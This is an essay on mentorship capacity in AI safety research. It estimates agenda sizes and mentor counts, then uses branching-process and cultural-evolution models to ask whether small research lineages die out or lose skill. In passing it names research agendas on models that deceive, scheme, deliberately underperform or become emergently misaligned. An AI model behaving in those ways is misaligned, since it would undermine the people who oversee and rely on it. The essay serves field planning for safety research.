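Arb's reviewers worked quickly and say they specialize in almost none of these areas. They asked 10 friends to review a draft and 50 safety researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Some errors still got through. A reader whose group was in the review pointed out that three of the group's papers were listed under titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work.

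The figures for the smallest agendas may be the most reliable. Counting three people is much easier than deciding whether the control agenda has 5 people or 50. Arb also thanks Vanessa Kosoy and Steve Byrnes, who work on two of the small agendas (learning-theoretic and brain-like), for helping with the review.

### Where does one agenda end and another begin?

The number of agendas depends on how finely someone divides the field. According to the *Methodology* of Arb's Shallow Review, an agenda can be a group of papers and organizations with similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The reviewers split and merged many entries and expect to redo the list in later years.

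They also organized the 2025 list less around well-known individuals and more around types of solution. This helps readers compare ideas but makes it harder to see who mentored whom. Two groups that never talk to each other could share an entry because they use similar methods, while a mentor and their former fellows could be spread over several entries.

Interpretability has 14 of the 74 entries. Counting it as a single agenda would reduce the total to 61, and using only Arb's broadest headings would reduce it to about seven.

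For mentorship, two projects should probably count as the same agenda if one mentor could supervise both well. Arb has separate entries for testing whether models deceive people, whether they scheme, and whether they deliberately underperform on tests. A mentor who had worked on one of these could probably supervise a project on any of them, since all three involve designing tests for a model that may be hiding something. Counting them separately understates how many mentors are available for each.

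Theoretical agendas may be harder to combine. The learning-theoretic agenda has its own extension of probability theory, infra-Bayesianism, which a mentor from another branch of theory would have to learn first. Even combined, the eight theoretical entries with estimates have only 14 to 73 people, while reverse-engineering models, just one of the 14 interpretability entries, has 100 to 200.

### Why the average is misleading

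In September 2025, 68 active technical AI safety organizations had about 620 FTEs in total, according to estimates drawn from their websites. An even split would put about eight FTEs on each of Arb's 74 entries, or about 89 on each of seven broad families.

The figure of 620 is probably too low. It leaves out most academics who work on safety outside safety organizations, as well as many Chinese institutes. It also includes only 40 people at Anthropic, or about three for each of the 13 safety teams Arb lists there. Other errors inflate the figure. For example, it counts Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

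The count is also a year old. The number of staff had been growing by about 21% a year, so there might be around 750 by now if that rate held. The number of organizations had been growing slightly faster, at 24% a year, so the average organization may be getting a little smaller.

Ten agendas with 80 people in total average eight people each, whether every agenda has eight or one has 71 and the other nine have one each. In the second case, nobody works on an agenda close to the average size.

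The real field is somewhat uneven in this way. If we take the low end of each of Arb's ranges, the 63 entries average 18 people, with a median of 10. Both figures are higher than eight partly because Arb counts some people under several entries. The five largest entries have 39% of the staff, and the 18 smallest have 4%.

Now suppose we pick a researcher at random, instead of an agenda, and ask how many people work on the same agenda as them. An agenda with *n* people is *n* times as likely to come up as an agenda with one, so the expected answer is

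Σ*n*² / Σ*n* ≈ 58,400 / 1,142 ≈ 51.

So the average researcher has about 50 people on their agenda, including themselves, while the typical agenda has about ten. This may explain some disagreement about how thin the field is, since most researchers can correctly say that plenty of people work on their agenda even though most agendas are small.

Double counting makes these figures less exact. Arb names Neel Nanda under five interpretability entries. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people, so adding the two estimates could count the same group twice. The overlap is good for mentorship, though, because someone who works on five neighbouring agendas can probably train people in several of them.

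### How many of these people could mentor?

MATS had 100 mentors for summer 2026, in seven tracks. Only two of the tracks, empirical research and theory, are mainly technical alignment. The others are strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, founding organizations, and biosecurity. If half to three quarters of the mentors were in the empirical and theory tracks, that would be 50 to 75 people.

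Many capable mentors don't take part in MATS in a given summer. Some take fellows through other programmes, and others only supervise their own colleagues. If a quarter of the 620 people could guide a newcomer's project well, there would be about 155 capable mentors. Both fractions are guesses, and the true number of mentors could easily be half or double that.

Splitting 150 mentors evenly among the 74 agendas would give each about two. If mentors were distributed in proportion to staff, the five largest agendas would have about 12 each, and the 18 smallest would share about six, or one for every three agendas.

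But the second calculation probably underestimates how many senior researchers small agendas have. A small agenda often consists of the person who started it and a few others, so fewer of its people are junior than in a large agenda. Three entries name only one researcher: Byrnes for brain-like AGI safety, Abram Demski for tiling agents, and Jeremy Gillen for one part of corrigibility (building AI systems that let people correct them). The names are only examples, so these agendas may have other researchers. Still, a small agenda often has one person who could mentor, and much less often has a second.

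The lists of names for large agendas can also overstate how many mentors are available. The ten people listed for pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both have written about interpretability, but neither is likely to meet with a fellow every week.

So a small agenda may have more mentors per newcomer than a large one and still be much more vulnerable to a mentor leaving. If one of 12 mentors leaves a large agenda, the other 11 can supervise that person's fellows, but a small agenda that loses its only mentor has nobody to take over. The problem in small agendas is therefore more likely to be that newcomers have no other mentor to turn to than that each mentor has too many newcomers.

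### A large agenda and a small one

Nanda's agenda is pragmatic interpretability, which uses fairly simple tools to solve specific safety problems without first trying to understand everything a model does. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. A mentor who took two fellows in each of three cohorts a year would need ten years to work with that many.

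Nanda also isn't the agenda's only mentor. Eight people wrote the paper that sets it out, including Arthur Conmy, who has his own MATS stream. Applicants to Nanda's stream do a short trial project, and Conmy interviews some of those Nanda doesn't have room for, so they may still find a mentor with similar views. A second stream also makes a mentor's bad habits easier to notice, because fellows from both streams can compare what their mentors told them.

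Demski's MATS stream is about when people can justifiably trust AI systems. It overlaps with the study of tiling agents, which asks how an AI system could change itself without losing its goals. Arb estimates that one to ten people work on tiling agents, and names only Demski.

Demski may also have trouble finding successors. He tells applicants that their fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone excellent at one skill but with almost none of the other could still be an acceptable fit, but might struggle with part of the work, such as writing proofs or seeing which theorems are useful. If one applicant in ten were strong at philosophy, one in ten were strong at mathematics, and the two skills were unrelated, only one in a hundred would be strong at both. The skills probably go together to some extent, but the pool of ideal applicants is probably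 still much smaller than the pool of people who can program and run experiments.

However, Demski's fellows have other people to learn from. Outside collaborators may join the weekly group meeting, and Arb names eight people under agent foundations, the wider agenda. One of them is Alex Altair of Dovetail, a small group that has run its own fellowship. If Demski stopped mentoring, agent foundations would still have somewhere to train people, but judgment about his particular questions, such as which definitions of trust have already failed, might be lost.

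Staff numbers for agent foundations can also change quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had about ten people working on agent foundations before that work ended in 2024. The other organizations in the 2025 count that focus mainly on agent foundations had about eight people between them. When the institute's team ended, the field therefore lost more than half of its organized staff, although some of those people may have continued independently.

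Researchers on a small agenda may also separate. Arb Research quotes Demski's description of a decade in which research partners began with a common project and then split up, often after a "deep disagreement in matters of taste". If that is common, an agenda with six senior people may gradually become six agendas with one each. But the split isn't always permanent. Demski adds that he and his usual colleagues later found they had returned to shared ground.

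The Alignment Research Center also has few people, but they are much less isolated from each other. It works on heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, and Arb estimates that one to ten people work on them. Fellows normally work in the centre's office, and some have several mentors. Five researchers in one office can probably hand on an agenda better than ten who live in different cities and meet twice a year, but we can't tell which situation an agenda is in from the number of staff.

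### Do universities have mentors that these lists miss?

Alignment agendas probably have many senior researchers, at least in interpretability and other experimental areas. Conference papers give some idea of how many. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 up to ICML 2026. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified 2,328 as AI safety. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

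Most of these papers don't seem to come from the organizations that mentoring programmes draw on. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organization, programme or funder. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the other 804.

Some of those 804 papers will have come from companies, but many must have come from university groups, where a professor usually supervises the work. If each senior author were responsible for four of the papers, there would be about 200 senior authors, more than the 150 mentors estimated above for the whole field. The figure of four is invented, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the number of senior authors to be negligible.

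Their students also get a much longer apprenticeship than fellows do. But not every author of a safety paper could lead alignment research. The classifier counted work on adversarial robustness, meaning methods for stopping small changes to an input from fooling a model. A professor could be an excellent judge of such experiments without having a view about how future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, and Kidd thinks a research lead needs such a view. Students might still learn a lot about designing experiments from this professor, then learn about the risks from someone else.

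The papers are also concentrated in a few subjects:

| Subject | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to be aligned | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |

Universities therefore seem to add the most mentors to agendas that already have many. Interpretability has 24 times as many papers as agent foundations, so a new professor who becomes interested in safety is much more likely to join interpretability.

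Some of the difference comes from where people publish. Arb lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year, compared with nine conference papers in eight years. Control researchers often write reports and blog posts, and many work at AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute or Redwood Research. Control may have many mentors who rarely publish at these conferences. Agent foundations also relies heavily on blog posts, but it has no comparable group of employers.

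### Small agendas can grow quickly

An agenda may have few senior people because it is new. In early 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many other ways. Arb calls the study of this effect, known as emergent misalignment, a new agenda. By the end of November, Arb estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it and listed 17 pieces of work.

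These people didn't need a mentor to spend years training them in emergent misalignment. Some, such as Owain Evans and James Chua, were also working on how models reason in writing, and much of what they knew about running experiments on language models carried over. A new experimental agenda might therefore be short of mentors for only months if its results are interesting enough.

Theoretical agendas would probably grow more slowly than experimental ones, because far fewer people have the necessary background and a newcomer can't learn the facts specific to an agenda by running 20 experiments in a week. The worry about thin mentorship is therefore strongest for small theoretical agendas that depend on one or two people, and fairly weak for large experimental ones. Doubling the number of alignment researchers might do little for these small agendas if nearly all the new people joined interpretability,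 but two more experienced people could make a big difference to an agenda that has only one.

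## When does a lineage with few mentors die out or lose skill?

A lineage with few mentors can die out through bad luck, even if each mentor trains more than one successor on average. It can also stay the same size but lose skill, if each generation copies the last one imperfectly and has too few good people to copy. Both claims come from models in probability theory and anthropology. Nobody has fitted these models to alignment research, so I invented the numbers I put into them, and the results only show what would follow if those numbers were right.

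### Dying out by chance

In 1873, Francis Galton asked how many surnames would disappear if they passed only from father to son. The model that answers his question, now called a branching process, also applies to mentors whose students may or may not become mentors.

If a mentor trains 12 fellows over a career, and each has a 10% chance of becoming a mentor on the same agenda, the average number of successors, or replacement number (R), is 1.2. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent, fairly rare events, about 30% of these mentors have no successor, 36% have one, 22% have two and 12% have three or more.

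Let *q* be the probability that a line starting with one mentor eventually ends. The line ends only if the lines of all the mentor's successors end too. If there are *k* successors, the probability of that is *qᵏ*, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

*q* = exp(R(*q* − 1)).

At R = 1.2, *q* is about 0.69, so more than two thirds of these lines end even though the average mentor more than replaces themselves. If R is 1 or less, every line ends eventually.

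| Chance that one mentor's line has ended | R = 0.9 | R = 1.2 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one generation | 41% | 30% | 14% |
| After three generations | 69% | 51% | 19% |
| After five generations | 80% | 58% | 20% |
| Eventually | 100% | 69% | 20% |

If producing a new mentor takes six years, three generations take 18 years. Someone who expects very powerful AI within ten years should mostly care about the first row, where the difference between R = 0.9 and R = 1.2 is only 11 percentage points.

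### Twelve mentors together or apart

Suppose R is 1.2 and twelve mentors work in one lineage. The lineage ends only if all twelve mentors' lines end, which has a probability of about 0.01.

Now suppose the twelve mentors work on twelve different agendas. Each lineage ends with probability 0.69, so we should expect about 3.8 to survive. But the chance that all twelve end is still 0.01. The expected number of mentors is also the same, at 14.4 after one generation and about 21 after three.

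So splitting mentors up doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of future mentors. It does mean that about eight of the twelve agendas eventually lose their lineage, but that could still be better than starting with only one agenda. Thin mentorship reduces the total number of mentors only if R is lower in small lineages than in large ones.

Suppose R is 0.9 while a lineage has only one mentor, and 1.2 whenever it has two or more. A lone mentor's line then ends with probability 0.81. On average, about 2.3 of the twelve separate lineages survive, and the chance that they all end rises to about 8%. That chance would still be about 1% if the twelve mentors had started in one lineage, so in this version splitting them up makes a complete loss much more likely.

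If R stayed at 0.9 however large a lineage grew, every lineage would end, though some would last a long time. Lineages would contain ten mentors on average, including the founder, but the median would be only two.

There are several reasons why R might be lower for lone mentors:

- A lone mentor who takes another job may leave fellows half trained, whereas a colleague on a large agenda could take them over.
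- A fellow can't become a mentor on an agenda that nobody will pay them to work on. Large agendas have several employers, but a small one may only have the mentor's own grant.
- Lone mentors have to explain all the basics themselves, which leaves less time for judgment.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite:

- Fellows on small agendas may get more attention. Students from small academic groups were more likely to train students of their own.
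- People who join an unpopular agenda may be unusually committed to it.
- A fellow who wants to take over from a lone mentor may have no rivals, while many fellows on a large agenda compete for a few senior jobs.

I think the number of employers probably matters most, because even a committed, well-trained fellow may have to leave for a job elsewhere. If so, R would depend on funding as much as on the mentor.

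A fall in R would be hard to detect. With 12 fellows per mentor, R drops from 1.2 to 0.9 if each fellow's chance of becoming a mentor drops from 10% to 7.5%. A study would need about 2,000 fellows each from small and large agendas for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. MATS has 631 alumni across all agendas, so the field's records could be much too small to show a difference that decides whether lineages survive.

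### Unequal mentors, closures and newcomers

The Poisson assumption is probably too optimistic because mentors differ a lot. If the number of successors follows the distribution that Malmgren and colleagues used for each type of mathematician's career, (1 − ξ)ξ*ᵏ*, then *q* = 1/R whenever R is above 1. At R = 1.2, each line ends with probability 0.83 instead of 0.69. On average, only two of twelve separate lineages survive, and a single lineage of twelve mentors ends with probability 0.11 instead of 0.01. At the same R, a lineage is more likely to die out the more it depends on a few exceptional mentors.

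The calculation also treats mentors' fates as independent, which makes large lineages look safer than they are. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agent foundations ended, a shared cause affected its researchers together. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each generation that an event such as a funder losing interest closes a whole lineage. Over three generations, that would end 27% of lineages, however many mentors they have. Twelve agendas with different funders are much less likely to all close at once.

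Experienced researchers can also move in from other agendas, which a simple branching process ignores. If R is below 1 and an average of *m* experienced newcomers arrive per generation, the number of mentors settles at an average of *m*/(1 − R). With R = 0.9 and one newcomer per generation, the agenda would average ten mentors and look healthy, even though all its lineages were dying out.

This matters most for agendas with close neighbours. Researchers quickly began studying emergent misalignment, and Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered subfields in the life sciences after a leading scientist died. An agenda that requires unusual mathematics would attract fewer newcomers, so its survival depends more on R.

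Estimating R from today's successful agendas will probably give too high a figure. If the true R is 1.2, founders whose lines survive for good average R(1 + *q*) successors, or about 2.0. Founders whose lines ended had fewer and are harder to find and interview. A fair estimate would need to start from a list of everyone who was mentoring in some past year, including those whose agendas have since disappeared.

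### Keeping mentors but losing skill

Counting mentors doesn't show whether a lineage is continuing with worse judgment. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled how such a decline could happen to a whole society.

Henrich suggests that Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians because isolation left them too few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappeared from the archaeological record more than 3,000 years ago.

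In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes each generation by

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

- *z̄* is the average skill, and Δ*z̄* is how much it changes in one generation.
- α is how far the most likely copy falls below the person it copies. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
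- β is how much the copies vary. It is large if people come away from the same demonstration with very different ideas.
- N is the number of learners who are in contact with each other.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided distribution (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich uses for skill.

The formula combines a gain and a loss. The best of N people is better than the average by β ln N, so copying the best person helps more in a large pool. But the average copy falls short of that person by α − 0.577β. Skill improves if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when N is above

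N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

With α/β = 3, this threshold is about 11 learners. In a pool of 24, the best person is 3.2β above average and the average learner ends up 2.4β below that person, so skill rises by about 0.8β per generation. If the same 24 people split into four pools of six with no contact between pools, the best person in each is only 1.8β above average, and skill falls by about 0.6β per generation.

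With α/β = 3, about one learner in 20 outdoes the person they copy. The chance that at least one person sets a new best is 70% in a pool of 24 and 26% in a pool of six.

The example depends on how hard the skill is to copy:

| α/β | Threshold | Change per generation, one pool of 24 | Change per generation, four pools of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 learners | +1.8β | +0.4β |
| 3 | 11 learners | +0.8β | −0.6β |
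| 4 | 31 learners | −0.2β | −1.6β |

Splitting the pool turns improvement into decline only if α/β is between about 2.4 and 3.8. Below that range, the skill is easy enough that all the pools improve, and above it, the skill is hard enough that they all get worse. A small agenda might therefore get better at routine work, such as running standard experiments, while getting worse at choosing problems. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly after bone tools had started to decline.

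He had much harder skills and larger populations in mind. In his example of a complex skill, a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns slow improvement into loss. If research taste were that hard to copy, the whole alignment field would be too small to keep it. That seems unlikely, because small groups of scientists have kept difficult skills for a long time. For example, the Moscow group that measured sapphire reported results for about 20 years while nobody else could match them.

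### Do fellows copy the best mentor?

Fellows usually work with one mentor each, and they can't all have the best one in the field. If learners copy an average mentor instead of the best one, nothing makes up for the copying loss. With α/β = 3, skill then falls by 2.4β per generation, however many mentors the agenda has. A large agenda protects judgment only if its fellows can watch several mentors and tell which one is worth copying.

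But a lineage can also select people after training them. Suppose a lone mentor trains 12 fellows, and the best of them becomes the next mentor. Henrich's formula with N = 12 gives the average difference in skill between the new mentor and the old one as −α + β(0.577 + ln 12). With α/β = 3, the new mentor is very slightly better on average. With the same ratio but only four fellows to choose from, the new mentor is worse by about 1.0β. So a lone mentor may be able to keep an agenda's standards high if enough fellows pass through and the best one stays.

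Both methods require someone to recognize who is best. This may be hard in alignment, where feedback on judgment is scarce. In an appendix, Henrich considers learners who can see success but not the skill behind it. The benefit of selection then depends on how much the skill contributes to success and on how much success attracts learners. If fellows choose mentors by reputation, and reputation depends mostly on writing well, the lineage will get better at writing and may lose judgment about alignment.

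### Is the model right about real societies?

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that the model works as claimed only if some people have implausibly high skill. They prefer the explanation that environmental risk, not population size, drives the complexity of tools. Their objection about skill may matter less for small groups, because with Henrich's distribution the best of 1,000 people is 6.9β above average, but the best of 24 is only 3.2β above.

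Besides Dwight Read and Claes Andersson, critics include Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, who question the assumption that people copy the best performer (*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, 2016). In simulations, population size and skill are not linked when learners copy the most common behaviour or only a parent. When learners copy someone at random, the two are linked only for some population sizes. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, at least at first.

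Henrich had already considered the case where people sometimes copy a parent and otherwise copy the best performer. He found that skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. So the disagreement is partly about whether people in these societies copied the best performer at all. A fellowship that assigns each fellow one mentor may fit the critics' account better than Henrich's.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a population that loses its most gifted members can make up for some of the loss by spending more time learning and practising. Similarly, fellows on a small agenda could stay for two years instead of three months.

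They also dispute the history. In their view, bone points are the only kind of tool that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were fairly easy to make. Tasmanians kept making things that were probably harder, such as woven baskets and bark canoes. This is a serious problem for Henrich's explanation, because his model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of cultural complexity, such as environmental risk. Only two, one of ten groups in Oceania and one of 45 food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex culture. The evidence for an effect of population size is stronger among farmers and herders than among hunter-gatherers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing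 Societies*, studied 40 food-producing groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

One possible reason is that larger societies have more specialists. When full-time blacksmiths do the metalwork, there are fewer people to learn it from, but each has had much more practice than someone who works metal occasionally. If practice explains the pattern, a researcher who has spent ten years on a small agenda might pass on better judgment than any of a dozen people who recently joined a popular one.

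### Experiments with groups of learners

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide how many people each learner sees. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment with 366 male students in which larger groups did better at improving and keeping tools (covered by Science News Explores in *Bigger groups make better tools*). However, in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Because researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data, the experiment doesn't help much in deciding how large an agenda should be.

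In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and reported a benefit from larger groups.

An experiment by Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, is closer to the situation of fellows. Participants could learn to use an image-editing tool from either five people in the previous laboratory "generation" or only one. Over ten generations, skill increased among those with five teachers but did not improve among those with one. A second experiment began with trained experts, and skill declined faster among learners with one teacher than among those with five.

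This is fairly good evidence that access to several teachers helps, at least with skills that people can demonstrate in a short session. It suggests that a programme could keep judgment from being lost, without hiring anyone, by letting each fellow watch several mentors review work. But learners could easily compare an edited picture with the original and see which teacher had done best. Feedback on research judgment comes much more slowly, and five mentors who disagree might confuse a fellow who can't yet tell which of them is right.

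More contact doesn't always help. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had students combine ingredients in a virtual task to cure a virus. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part in groups of six.

*Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, describes an experiment with groups of six people. In some groups, everyone could see each other's solutions throughout. In others, people worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that none of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% of the partly connected ones. There were 24 groups, so if half were in each condition, 58% would be seven groups out of twelve.

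The likely explanation is that people who can all see the best solution so far will all copy it, so they follow one path and may never make the other discovery. Pairs can follow different paths for a while, then combine what they found when members move between pairs. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) likewise argue in *Divide and conquer* that culture accumulates fastest in partly divided populations.

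This result fits alignment better than Henrich's model does in one respect, because nobody knows which agenda will work and a discovery on one could help another. But the pairs in the experiment still exchanged members. If researchers on separate agendas never read each other's work or change groups, they can't combine their ideas. The students also knew when a cure had improved, whereas researchers may disagree for years about whether an agenda has made progress.

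### When a divided field shrinks

Henrich's result depends on people copying the best performer, but a divided population can lose knowledge even if they don't. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) modelled populations divided into guilds, which are groups of specialists that share no tools with other groups. People invent new tools at a constant rate. In each time step, the chance that a guild loses a given tool is inversely proportional to the guild's size and rises with the number of tools it has to remember.

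Dividing into guilds helps large populations because each person has to remember only a fraction of the tools. With 1,000 people, ten guilds kept about 3,540 tools between them, while an undivided population kept about 2,850. Below about 800 people, the undivided population did better. A guild of ten people had between zero and twelve tools.

The guilds lost their advantage when the population suddenly shrank from 1,000 people to 200. The undivided population kept about 850 tools, or 30% of what it had, while the ten guilds together kept about 170, or 5%. Ben-Oren and colleagues found an even wider gap when each population started at a size that suited it. Ten guilds cut from 2,500 people to 200 kept about 1% of their tools, and an undivided population cut from 300 to 200 kept about 68%, but the guilds had also lost a much larger share of their people.

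These figures depend on hypothetical rates of invention and loss, so we can't apply them directly to the 620 or so people in technical AI safety organizations. Agendas also share far more knowledge than the model's guilds do. An interpretability researcher and a control researcher may use the same programming tools, read the same papers and run the same statistical checks. As Ben-Oren and colleagues note, the model covers only the knowledge that each guild keeps to itself. But it suggests that small agendas could seem stable while funding is growing, then lose a lot of specialized judgment if funding falls sharply.

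Counting people can also overstate how safe a skill is. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* reports that a population's effective size for keeping a skill can be much smaller than its headcount when a few people teach many others. An agenda with 30 researchers who all trained under one mentor may have little more variety to draw on than that mentor had.

### What papers, code and recorded talks change

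In Henrich's model, each generation can learn only from the one before it, so a pool of six with α/β = 3 loses about 0.6β of average skill per generation, or about 3.2β over five. Researchers, however, can go back to older work. If a record let each new generation copy the best person so far as well as if they were still there, average skill would stay about 2.4β below that person's and fall no further. Each generation of six would also have a 26% chance of producing someone better, whom later generations could then copy from the record. Over five generations, the chance of at least one improvement would be 78%, so even a small lineage would tend to get better.

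That is too optimistic for knowledge that records capture badly. If learning from a record instead of a person raises α/β from 3 to 5, the chance that at least one of six learners surpasses the original falls from 26% to 4% per generation. For a skill like building the TEA laser, the chance may be close to zero.

Code is often a better record than a paper. In one experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players saw the full combination of resources needed to make an item and could easily reproduce it, while others saw only part of the combination and had to infer the rest. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher publishes complete code for a probe, a newcomer can repeat the analysis exactly, so α is close to zero for that part of the work. But the code probably won't include the 30 probes that the researcher tried and dropped, or the reasons for dropping them.

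Recorded talks increase N, because fellows on any agenda can watch the best researcher explain a decision. A recorded project meeting would be even more useful, because it would show someone reacting to a result before they knew how the project turned out. Neither kind of recording can give fellows feedback on their own mistakes.

Records also make dying out less final for a research lineage than for a surname, because a researcher can restart an agenda from its papers and code. How much the gap sets them back would depend on the agenda. If it is experimental, they could run the old code and find out within days where their understanding was wrong. With a theoretical agenda, they might have all the proofs and still spend a year on a definition that the last mentor had tried and never written about.

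## Would fewer, larger lineages do better?

Larger lineages would probably train people better, since each newcomer would have several experienced researchers to learn from. But a fixed number of mentors can staff only a few large lineages, so the field would try fewer approaches to alignment. The choice depends mostly on how much an agenda's chance of success falls when it has fewer people, and nobody has measured that.

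### Why concentrate mentors?

In a lineage with six mentors, a fellow who doubts one mentor's advice can ask another. If one mentor leaves, the other five can still train successors.

Peers matter too. Rocket and colleagues report that half of the winter 2023-24 MATS fellows who didn't choose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme chose the other fellows. But these peers came from every stream, so the finding may support putting several agendas in one building more than it supports merging them.

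Some of the best data on group size come from a 2008 assessment of research at British universities, which helps funding bodies decide how much money each university gets. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses it to compare the average quality of each group's research with the number of researchers in the group. In applied mathematics, quality rose with group size up to about 12 or 13 people, then rose much more slowly. In physics, where most of the groups were experimental, the turning point came at about 25.

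Their explanation is that researchers improve each other's work. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other, so one group of twelve has 66 pairs, while four groups of three have only 12 in total. Past a certain size, nobody can keep up with everyone else, and the group breaks into smaller circles.

Kenna and Berche also calculate where an extra researcher would help most. In applied mathematics, a group of fewer than about six people gains less from a new member than a large group does, while a group of six to 12 gains more. In physics, the lower threshold is about 13. So their results support building up a group of three or merging it with others, but not enlarging a group of 50.

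Good groups may also grow because they attract people and money, which could produce a similar pattern without any benefit from size. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper about the same model, argues that, if this were the cause, quality should keep rising with size instead of levelling off. It also reports that multiple citation analyses found no threshold below which research is poor. Pure mathematics didn't fit the model either, and Kenna and Berche remark that a pure mathematician may do quite well alone. Agent foundations might be more like pure mathematics than physics, in which case its researchers would lose less by working in small groups.

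### Why spread them?

MATS wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" because some agendas may fail and others may work only in combination. Rocket and colleagues explain that a mentor's value to the programme depends on who else is in it. They also worry that MATS could steer the whole field by accident, since it had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers.

About 44% of the fellows in that cohort worked on interpretability. MATS then decided to support less interpretability and more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. By winter 2024-25, interpretability's share had fallen to 23%. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to mentor that winter, compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control.

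This made the portfolio more balanced, but most of the places went to other areas that already had many researchers. Only 13% of fellows were in the "agency" track, which combined agent foundations with work on cooperation between AI systems and on learning human values. A programme can therefore diversify a lot without doing much for agendas with only one mentor.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, holds parts of both views. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he compares MATS to an index fund and criticizes the field for having been "argmaxy", or too inclined to put everything into whichever agenda looks best. But he also thinks the "central ideas are still our actual best bets" and need more people. He would not advise a very good experimenter to give up experiments and look for a new paradigm. He expects new ideas to come mainly from senior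 researchers, including experts from other fields.

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 mostly wanted to hire researchers who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. But most of the technical organizations expected people who start new agendas to become more valuable within two years. MATS Research suggests that training people to start agendas may already be worth more to the field than training more people for existing ones. It hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the interviewees' forecast.

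If the forecast is right, the field will probably get more lineages that start with one mentor. One track of the new MATS Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months, is only for people founding an agenda or an organization, not people who want to join or extend an existing agenda.

Another reason to spread mentors is that people who train together can make the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety research has clustered around a few ideas because researchers and their funders live and work closely together. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. It also describes a paper warning that research on scheming AI systems could repeat the errors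 of scientists who studied language in apes 50 years ago. Like those scientists, a close-knit group that expects a certain result may see it in ambiguous behaviour.

Six mentors who trained under the same person may all give a fellow the same opinion. As earlier sections described, students often did better after leaving their mentor's topics, and partly separated groups found solutions that fully connected groups missed. But Transformer's criticism applies to a community that already has dozens of agendas. Adding more agendas won't make people's opinions more independent if the same few people train, fund and advise the researchers on all of them.

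The answer also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. MATS said in 2023 that it was trying to run as much safety research in parallel as the supply of mentors and talented newcomers sensibly allowed. It thought that slower, more careful work in sequence would be wiser if powerful AI were further away, because growing a field quickly has risks.

### Three large agendas or twelve small ones?

Suppose the field can either staff three agendas well or split the same people among twelve. Each large agenda has a 20% chance of success and each small one has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is

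- 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% with three large agendas
- 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% with twelve small ones.

The numbers are invented, and a small change in the second one reverses the result:

| Chance that each small agenda succeeds | Chance that at least one of twelve succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3% | 31% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 5.4% | 49% |
| 8% | 63% |

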